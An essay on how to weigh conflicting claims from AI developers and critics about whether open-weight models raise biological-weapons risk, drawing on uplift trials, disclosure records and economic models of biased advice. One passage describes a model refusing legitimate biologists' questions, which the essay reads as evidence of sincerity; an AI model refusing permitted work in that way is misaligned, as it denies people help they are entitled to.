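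Expertise in biological risk is harder to get than money. Meta relied on consultants with decades of experience in biodefence and kept its most sensitive tests on an isolated computing cluster. Even its specialists disagreed about which mistakes would make a plan fail. SecureBio offers some of its tests on request, but it might reasonably hesitate to send questions about pathogens to every company that asks, and Chinese developers may find American specialists particularly hard to hire. The shortage of experts could explain much of Moonshot's silence, but not Meta's in 2025, since Meta had worked with such experts on Llama 3 the year before.

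Developers could also say that their models were too far behind to need testing, which was probably true in 2023. By 2026 the best open models answered virology questions far better than human experts, so a developer could no longer assume that its model was too far behind.

Zhang (2026) observes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that governments have mostly required developers to be transparent about their practices and have not prescribed particular technical measures. In Europe, open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, but the exemption ends once a model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Meta declined to sign the European code of practice that spells out these duties.

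The best explanation for the gaps in testing and disclosure is that requirements are weak and testing brings no commercial reward. Cost and scarce expertise explain the missing laboratory trials, but not the missing scores on tests that a company could run in days. Disclosure also grew once laws required more of it, which is consistent with developers having had no pressing reason to publish before. Deliberate avoidance would produce much the same record, but no internal documents proving it have been made public.

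### Proposals that would change the incentive

A developer can commit to publishing a risk assessment before it knows the result. In its 2026 framework, Meta promises to publish a report on every frontier release, open or closed, with its biological risk assessment and the reasons for its decision. If a report were missing, people could see that Meta had broken its promise, whereas nobody could notice a missing test in 2025. Meta still decides which of its models count as frontier, and it may leave out details it considers dangerous or commercially sensitive.

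Zhang suggests that developers also specify before testing what kind of attacker they are considering, including the attacker's skills, money and time, much as medical researchers register a trial before starting it. A company could not then respond to an unfavorable result by saying it had been concerned about a less capable attacker.

Staged release, which Casper et al. and Tse et al. both recommend, would let outsiders examine a model before its release becomes irreversible. Two governments published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking capabilities in the eleven days between its launch and the planned release of its weights. Automated biology tests would probably fit into a similar period, but a trial with human participants would not.

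All of these measures are voluntary, so a company that expects bad results can decline them. Amodei's proposal to make the same tests mandatory for all sufficiently capable models would remove that choice. The developer in the example at the start of this section would have to spend the $2 million even if it feared the results. It would still want to pass, though, and could pick a lenient examiner if the choice were left to it. A mandatory test would therefore work better if a public body chose the examiner and received the results directly.

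## Whether opposed interests cancel out or inform

Companies that sell closed models also have a financial interest in what legislators believe about biological weapons. If a law kept the strongest open-weight models off the market, some people who now run them for the price of the hardware would pay for Claude or GPT instead. A reader who discounts Meta's reassurances because Meta profits from them therefore has to decide whether to discount Anthropic's warnings for the same reason.

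### The charge against the closed laboratories

In October 2023, while he worked for Meta, Yann LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that shield established companies from competitors (Tech Newsday, *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good*, 2023). In late 2025, Anthropic reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out almost unaided, and a senator called for tougher regulation. LeCun responded that such companies used questionable studies to scare people into rules that would hurt open models (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*).

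David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar, agreed with him. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups.

OpenAI is open to the same charge as Anthropic. Two days before the industry's July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that closed laboratories stood to benefit from the extra scrutiny. OpenAI signed the letter within days.

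Anthropic published Dario Amodei's reply on 27 July. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban but conceded that stopping American businesses from using open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition. He wrote that this had never been his goal, and that such a ban would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

His denial answers only the simplest form of the charge. If the mandatory tests that Amodei wants had a pass mark, they might keep the strongest open models off the market without a ban, since only a closed developer could add filters to make a failing model pass. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander called Anthropic's statement ambiguous for a similar reason. Amodei had praised open models that lack dangerous capabilities, while the industry expected open models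 to be dangerously good at hacking within a year. Amodei says tests should determine whether open models are riskier, and he pointed to research on training methods that might make them safer.

In August he added that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the largest developers and favour smaller ones. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports his point that many of these rules exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. Without an exemption, a rule that cost every developer $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of the revenue of a company making $65 billion, roughly Anthropic's annual pace at the time, but 10% of the revenue of a company making $500 million. The larger company might therefore profit from the rule despite its cost. Exempting the smaller company removes that advantage, though it doesn't help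 a large open-weight developer such as Meta.

Anthropic has also backed rules that would cost it more than the alternatives. It endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months and let the state fine companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions, according to Axios. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have chosen the cheaper bill. Still, outsiders can't tell how far money shapes Anthropic's views. People who already feared AI may have joined Anthropic for that reason, just as people sceptical of the risks may have joined Meta.

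### A critic who read the citations

1a3orn's *Propaganda or Science* (2023) makes a more careful case against the people who warn about open models. The pseudonymous writer followed up every citation on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The policy paper argued that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to publish.

The experiment that such papers cited most often came from a team that included Kevin Esvelt. Students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and the chatbots gave them some alarming answers. But no comparison group used a search engine for the same task, so the experiment could not show whether the chatbots had added anything. A second experiment, which used a copy of Meta's Llama 2 with its refusals removed, also lacked a comparison group. Much of the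 remaining support came from Anthropic, which had worked with specialists for more than 150 hours and published its conclusions without the data.

1a3orn then looked at who had funded the work. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation concerned about AI risk, had given at least $5 million to the Centre and about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the first experiment's authors worked. It had also funded other organisations whose papers cited the experiment. Perhaps the foundation sincerely wanted to know whether open models were dangerous, and the researchers happened to leave out the control group. Or perhaps it wanted research good enough to cite, and got it.

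1a3orn's critique of motives is much better than most because it begins by showing what is wrong with the evidence. Its best point holds whichever explanation is true. Apart from Anthropic's unpublished data, 1a3orn found no step in the research that could have led anyone to conclude that open models were fine. A study that would report danger whether or not it existed is no better as evidence than a denial from a company that denies everything.

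A coauthor of the second experiment replied in the comments, agreeing that a search-engine control would have made the study substantially more rigorous and that the paper did not establish that current open models significantly raised the risk. But the coauthor defended the forecast that later models would work as cheap tutors, explaining difficult material to people who could not follow the original papers. The 2026 trial by Zhang and colleagues, which had an internet-only control group, supports that forecast for work at a computer. So the researchers were largely right about later models, although the critic was right about the 2023 evidence.

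Other commenters thought the essay overstated its case. The essay described the policy paper as an argument for banning powerful open models, but the paper said in a footnote that it was not claiming existing models were already too risky. An employee of another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could recall only one occasion when the foundation had asked for specific work. 1a3orn preferred a paper which found that knowledge was not the main obstacle to making a weapon, and the same commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute where the researcher behind that paper was based.

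The shared funding is weak evidence that anyone slanted a result, but it is a better reason not to count five organisations that cite one another as five independent sources. It also doesn't show that the whole safety movement wants open weights restricted. Alexander, who belongs to the movement, writes that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral on the question, though some have proposed policies incompatible with open weights.

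### If the two biases cancel

One response to these opposed interests is to ignore motives and look only at the evidence. Meta profits when people worry less about AI-enabled biological risk and Anthropic profits when they worry more, so on this view the reasons to distrust each company cancel out. This approach holds both sides to the same standard and doesn't require guessing what executives privately think. It is the right approach for claims that anyone can check, such as whether an experiment had a control group.

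Hearing from opposed interests works less well for claims that readers have to take on trust. The listener in the earlier example thought a model had a 30% chance of posing a serious biological risk. The interested sceptic denied serious risk for 98% of harmless models and 85% of dangerous ones. A second speaker with exactly the opposite bias would warn about 98% of dangerous models and 85% of harmless ones.

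Among 300 dangerous models, the sceptic denies the risk and the second speaker warns of it in about 250 cases, which is 85% of 98% of them. Among 700 harmless models, they disagree in the same way in about 583 cases. When the listener hears this disagreement, the chance that the model is dangerous is 250 out of 833, or 30%, the same as before either of them spoke.

The two statements cancel, but the listener's estimate stays at 30% rather than falling to zero. The fact that both sides are biased does not mean there is nothing to worry about. A legislator who would have wanted precautions at 30% before the hearing should still want them afterwards.

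Two real speakers are also unlikely to be biased to exactly the same degree. A more discriminating second speaker might warn about 95% of dangerous models but only 50% of harmless ones. The same disagreement would then occur for about 242 dangerous models and 343 harmless ones, so belief in the danger should rise to about 41%, even though the sceptic denies it. If the sceptic also concedes the risk, the figures are 43 dangerous models and seven harmless ones, and belief should reach about 86%.

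| What the listener hears | Belief if the second speaker is as biased as the sceptic | Belief if the second speaker is more discriminating |
|---|---|---|
| The sceptic denies the risk, the second speaker warns of it | 30% | 41% |
| Both warn | 79% | 86% |
| Both deny | 5% | 4% |

The calculation assumes that, once we know whether a model is dangerous, the sceptic's statement doesn't help to predict the other speaker's. But real companies read the same studies and each other's press releases. If the second speaker warns only because the sceptic has conceded, the second warning adds nothing, and belief should stay at the 76% justified by the sceptic's concession alone. Likewise, if the second speaker automatically contradicts every denial, its warning adds nothing and belief should stay at 27%.

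Nobody knows the true rates for Anthropic or Meta, but the record gives some hints. Closed laboratories don't always report the worst. OpenAI judged its o3 model to be below its "High" threshold for biology, and the assessors in Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview found none of the plans fully workable. This matters because if a laboratory called every model a bioweapons threat, readers would have no reason to heed its next warning.

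### Looking for someone with no stake

Another response is to distrust both sides and listen only to people who gain nothing either way. There is some support for this in medicine, where industry-sponsored trials reach favourable conclusions more often than other trials do. The earlier example also supports it, since a disinterested expert's denial lowered belief from 30% to 9%, while the interested sceptic's lowered it only to 27%.

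That expert, however, was well informed as well as disinterested. A disinterested commentator who knows little about the models might deny serious risk for 60% of harmless ones and 50% of dangerous ones. Such a denial should lower belief that a model is dangerous only to about 26%, so it is hardly more useful than the company's. The people who know most about what a model can do in biology usually work for the company that made it or depend on it for access.

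It can also be hard to tell from outside whether a group is financially independent. MindBlog's *How the insiders win* (2021) summarises research by Bertrand and colleagues on how American companies and non-profits comment on proposed federal rules. Soon after a company donates to a non-profit, the non-profit becomes more likely to comment on rules that the company has commented on. Its comments also resemble the company's more closely than other non-profits' comments do. Regulators' discussion of the final rule is closer to the company's comments when its recent grantees have commented too. Companies may choose to fund groups that already agree with them, so the donations may not have changed anyone's mind. But either way, a regulator who counts the non-profit as a separate, disinterested voice is mistaken.

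Conflicts of interest affect both sides of the argument about open weights. Safety groups may depend on foundations that worry about AI, and academics who study open models need those models for their work. The largest laboratory trial received funding from the AI industry's forum. Government testers have the least stake in either business model, but their governments want to win a technological race with China, and the testers often rely on companies for access before release.

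Legislators should therefore give more weight to claims from independent sources, but still hear claims from interested ones. If they had listened only to disinterested parties, they would have missed OpenAI's study of how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss, because no outsider had the means to carry it out that summer. They would also have missed Meta's admission that Muse Spark was high-risk before safeguards.

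### Reading the pattern

A reader can also learn from whether speakers with opposed interests agree. In the table above, a dispute between two equally biased speakers provides no evidence, but their agreement is strong evidence for whichever view they share. If Nvidia and Anthropic both said that an open model was too dangerous to publish, a legislator should take that much more seriously than the same statement from Anthropic and another closed laboratory.

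This approach depends on identifying the interests correctly, which is harder than it looks. a16z owns shares in OpenAI as well as in open-weight companies, and Nvidia sells chips to both open-weight and closed developers. Anyone who assumed that closed laboratories always oppose open weights would have read OpenAI's and Google's signatures on the July letter as a major concession, when the companies may have signed as a courtesy and given up little. Economists have studied more precisely when a listener can learn from people who want to influence the decision.

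### What economic models add

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most models of advice into two groups. In one, speakers can say anything, true or false, and the listener can't check. In the other, speakers hold evidence they can withhold but can't fake.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studied the first kind. To illustrate its result, suppose a company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from zero to ten, with every level equally likely beforehand. The government wants its precautions to match the danger, while the company wants them one point weaker. If the government believed exact numbers, the company would report one point too low. The government would learn to add the point back, the company would lower its reports further, and the numbers would soon mean nothing.

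A vaguer report can still be credible and tell the government a little. The company says "low" when the danger is below seven and "high" when it is above. The government responds with precautions of 3.5 or 8.5, the middle of each range. When the danger is exactly seven, the company would like precautions of six, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to mislead at any level of danger. If the company wanted precautions at least 2.5 points weaker than the government did, even this report would be uninformative, because the company would say "low" whatever it knew.

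Crawford and Sobel showed that talk can carry more information the closer the two parties' interests are. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can reveal everything when their interests match the listener's, but reveals nothing when the two are directly opposed. AI companies fall somewhere in between, since none of them wants a pandemic. Their unsupported assurances about biology deserve some weight, but a legislator should expect them to be vague.

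Whether opposed interests inform a listener depends partly on whether the speakers can show evidence. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. A listener who knows what a speaker wants and what evidence the speaker must have may not need a second speaker. If a company withholds a test result, such a listener assumes the result was bad. A less sophisticated listener can't do this, and competition in general doesn't fully make up for it. But when the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, the listener needs less expertise, because one side will want to publish any fact the other wants to hide.

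Dewatripont and Tirole explained in 1999 why it may help to have advocates look for evidence. An investigator who is rewarded for changing the decision has little reason to search both sides, because good evidence on each side may leave the decision unchanged. Two opposing advocates who are each rewarded for winning will both keep searching. For example, anyone could have noticed that the early biology experiments lacked a control group, but someone who wanted to defend open models checked every citation and wrote several thousand words about what was missing.

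In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) consider two experts who know the truth and speak in turn to a listener who can't check their advice. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, and letting them rebut each other can then reveal the whole truth. A committee on open weights would therefore learn more from one witness from Nvidia and one from Anthropic, each with time to reply, than from a long panel of venture capitalists.

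Something like this happened in July 2026, when the industry letter did not mention pathogens and Amodei replied that biology may favour the attacker. His reply gave readers the main exception to the letter's argument. They still needed the letter for much of the case for open models, although Amodei agreed with parts of it.

Shapiro (2014) adds, in *Special Interests and the Media*, that rival interests can each find experts to speak for them in the press more easily when specialists really disagree. The public can therefore learn something from how easily each side finds them, but a journalist who always quotes one expert from each side hides that information.

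### Why biology is harder than these models assume

Secrecy is the most obvious difficulty. Milgrom and Roberts considered facts that a speaker could show to the listener, but a laboratory can't publish the details of an experiment that made a pathogen easier to produce. It has to publish a summary, which readers usually can't check. Claims about biology therefore fit Milgrom and Roberts's model less well and fit Crawford and Sobel's better, in which a biased speaker can communicate only roughly.

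The two sides also know different things. A closed laboratory can see what its users ask and how often they seem to want a weapon. It can also test its own models without filters. Open-weight developers don't see how people use the models they download, so they have no records of their own to challenge a closed laboratory's account of attempted misuse. Krishna and Morgan assumed that both experts were perfectly informed, which is far from true here.

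Rivals can check claims about open models more easily than claims about closed ones. Anthropic can download Kimi K2.5 and test it, as Meta did, but Moonshot can't inspect Anthropic's private misuse records. So if an open-weight developer calls its model harmless, well-equipped rivals could prove it wrong. Their silence would be evidence for the developer's claim, but only mild evidence, because a rival that found something dangerous might keep quiet to avoid alerting attackers.

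Adding an opposed speaker can even leave the listener less informed. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies speakers who can hide evidence but can't fake it, and who must pay to disclose it. For example, a developer might have a mildly reassuring test result that would be expensive to publish, because biologists and lawyers would have to remove anything hazardous first. If the developer is the only speaker, it may publish anyway, since regulators would otherwise suspect the worst. But if it expects another company's evidence to move regulators towards the truth anyway, it gains less from publishing and may decide not to. When both companies reason like this, regulators can end up knowing less than if they had consulted only one.

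The effect reverses when it costs money to hide evidence rather than to disclose it, for instance because a company that conceals a result risks a fine. Each speaker then discloses more because the other does, and a second speaker always helps the listener. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury. Penalties for hiding a biological test result could have a similar effect on AI companies. Making disclosure cheaper is less reliable, because in this model it can leave the listener worse off when there are two speakers.

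Open and closed developers also share some interests. Both would rather avoid liability for what their users do, and OpenAI and Meta both opposed SB 1047. On such questions, a legislator who hears from one of each is hearing from two experts with the same bias, and Krishna and Morgan found that in this case the second expert adds nothing.

### When a company calls its own product dangerous

When a closed laboratory warns that its own model could help make weapons, it is also saying that the model is powerful, so the warning is less clearly against the laboratory's interest than it seems.

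When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview with warnings about its ability to find security flaws, LeCun dismissed the alarm as "BS from self-delusion", according to Telecom Live's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. He was responding to a security company's claim that smaller, cheaper models could reproduce much of the analysis. Someone who deludes himself isn't lying, so LeCun's phrase fits badly with the picture of a calculated lobbying strategy.

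Anthropic's warnings have had drawbacks for the company. *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports a *Financial Times* count in which about five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 for OpenAI and Sam Altman. In June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and some technologists blamed the company's own warnings. The models came back only after what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls a fragile truce.

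The ban was costly for Anthropic, which is some evidence that its warnings weren't just advertising. But the cost shows sincerity only if Anthropic expected it, and the company may not have expected its warnings to lead to a ban on its own products. The damage also doesn't seem to have lasted. Kahn cites a report that the company's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August.

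According to The Next Web, Anthropic responded to the order by arguing that the restricted capability was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Open-weight developers have made this marginal-risk argument for years. Anthropic may have been right, and so may the earlier warnings, because a capability can be both dangerous and common. But closed laboratories evidently find the marginal-risk argument persuasive when a restriction applies to them.

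A general warning about powerful AI is therefore poor evidence of what a developer believes, because it may attract as many customers and investors as it frightens away. Precautions that annoy paying customers are better evidence. Alexander remarks on how quickly Claude Fable "seizes up" when asked a biology question, though he adds that it has since become slightly more graceful. When the model refuses to help a legitimate biologist, Anthropic loses goodwill and perhaps a subscription, and the refusal doesn't make the model look clever. Such refusals suggest that people at Anthropic believe what they say about biology, though they could still be mistaken.

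Alexander's essay is a less obvious statement against interest. Many supporters of open weights suspect his circle of wanting a ban, and he expects open weights to become unsustainable eventually. Yet he argues against campaigning for restrictions now. Among the attacks by non-state groups in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism, he writes, the median death toll is zero, and he expects AI to make attackers twice as effective long before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first AI-assisted attack would then probably be small, and governments would react. He admits that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning, because attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast. His argument loses him some standing with allies who want faster action, so a sceptic can cite it more persuasively than another statement from a16z.

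### Who asked Congress to screen DNA orders

In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies, including Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, signed an open letter asking Congress for a law about biological weapons. Someone who wants to build a virus from scratch needs synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. The letter, reproduced in Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), calls for a law requiring these companies to check orders for dangerous sequences, verify customers and keep records.

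The signatories wrote that the evidence about present-day threats is "genuinely mixed", that there is a real possibility of AI eroding the knowledge barriers, and that support for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. Some readers took their statement as a striking admission from the industry. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) was less cautious than the signatories, with a headline that described them as warning Congress that AI makes bioweapons too easy to create.

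The letter wasn't much of a statement against interest for the AI companies. DNA manufacturers would do the screening and bear most of the cost, while the AI companies would gain another argument against regulating their models. Two members of Congress had already proposed controls on physical tools as an alternative to SB 1047. A cynic could read the letter as an attempt to shift the burden to another industry.

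That reading is less convincing because several leaders of DNA companies signed too, including the chief executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. But their companies could also benefit from a legal duty to screen orders. Many large manufacturers already do so voluntarily, so the duty would mainly raise costs for competitors that don't. People raise the same suspicion of regulatory capture about Anthropic.

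In this case the rule looks worthwhile whatever the motives. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) cite a British analysis in which screening produced about £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect broadly similar results in the United States. They also argue that uniform standards would help prevent capture. Two of them work for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, so readers may want to check the estimate, which they can do without trusting Sam Altman.

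The list of signatories is more informative than the chief executives' names at the top. It includes several people with ties to open models or to earlier opposition to AI laws:

- Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer.
- Paul Graham, who founded Y Combinator, and Ankit Gupta, one of its general partners.
- Aviya Skowron, the head of policy at EleutherAI, which publishes open models.
- Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the best-known paper on the marginal risk of open models.
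- Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047.

Kevin Esvelt, whose early experiments 1a3orn had criticized, signed the same text. So people who had disagreed for years about open weights agreed that AI might make biological weapons easier to obtain. This is agreement across opposed interests, but only on what the text claims, which is a possibility and a trend.

Nobody on the published list gives Nvidia, a16z, Hugging Face or Mistral as an employer, and neither LeCun nor Sacks appears on it. These absences are weak evidence. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2026) counted only 69 signatories at the launch, and the organisers may not have asked people from these companies, LeCun or Sacks to sign. People signed as individuals, which some employers discourage.

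Their absence is still a little surprising, because sceptics who argue that materials and equipment are the real obstacle for an attacker should want screening to make those as hard to obtain as possible. Better screening would also make open release safer and weaken the argument for restricting it. A firm that opposes rules for models could support screening and give up almost nothing. Legislators could learn more by asking a16z and Nvidia whether they support screening than from the missing signatures.

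### Rules for weighing two interested sides

A reader who meets the next pair of conflicting statements about AI and biological weapons can apply a few rules:

- Write down how likely the danger seemed before either side spoke. If both would have said the same thing regardless, go back to that figure.
- Find out whether the speaker has ever reached the opposite conclusion. A laboratory that has cleared some models is worth hearing when it warns about another, and a sceptic who has admitted some dangers is worth hearing when denying one.
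- Count separate sources of evidence instead of speakers. Ten organisations that cite one experiment have one experiment between them, and so do ten investors who cite one null result.
- When opponents agree, believe the narrowest version that both accepted. The signatories of the DNA letter agreed that AI might lower the barriers, and a headline that says it already has goes further than they did.
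- Before giving extra credit for a statement against interest, work out who would pay if people believed it, whether the speaker expected to pay, and whether competitors would pay more.
- If the evidence is secret for good reason, ask who outside the company has seen it. A public body that has read the full results and confirms the overall finding is worth more than another assurance from the company or another accusation from its rival.
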